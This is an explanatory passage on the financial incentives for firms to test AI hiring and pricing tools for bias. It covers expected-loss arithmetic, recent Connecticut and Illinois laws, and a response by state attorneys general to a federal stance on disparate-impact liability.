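A retailer that cares only about money will not test. If its lawyers can keep the test secret, so that its chance of losing in court stays at 1%, it can test, keep the deduction and still expect to gain $5,000. But if courts treated missing records as a sign of guilt, and the chance of losing rose to 4% for a retailer that never tested, not testing would lead to an expected loss of $20,000. The cheapest choice would then be to test and drop the deduction.

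Under a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026, employers can't defend themselves against a discrimination claim by saying that they used an automated tool, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. The state's human rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Employers can therefore hope for better treatment if they test and fix problems, but they can't rely on testing alone. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect.

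The federal government is reducing the risk for companies while these states raise it. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* that 14 state attorneys general responded in September to the Justice Department's opinion against disparate-impact liability, issuing joint guidance that the doctrine remains valid under both state and federal law. The cost of a biased model to a national employer therefore depends on where the employer's applicants live and where its software comes from.
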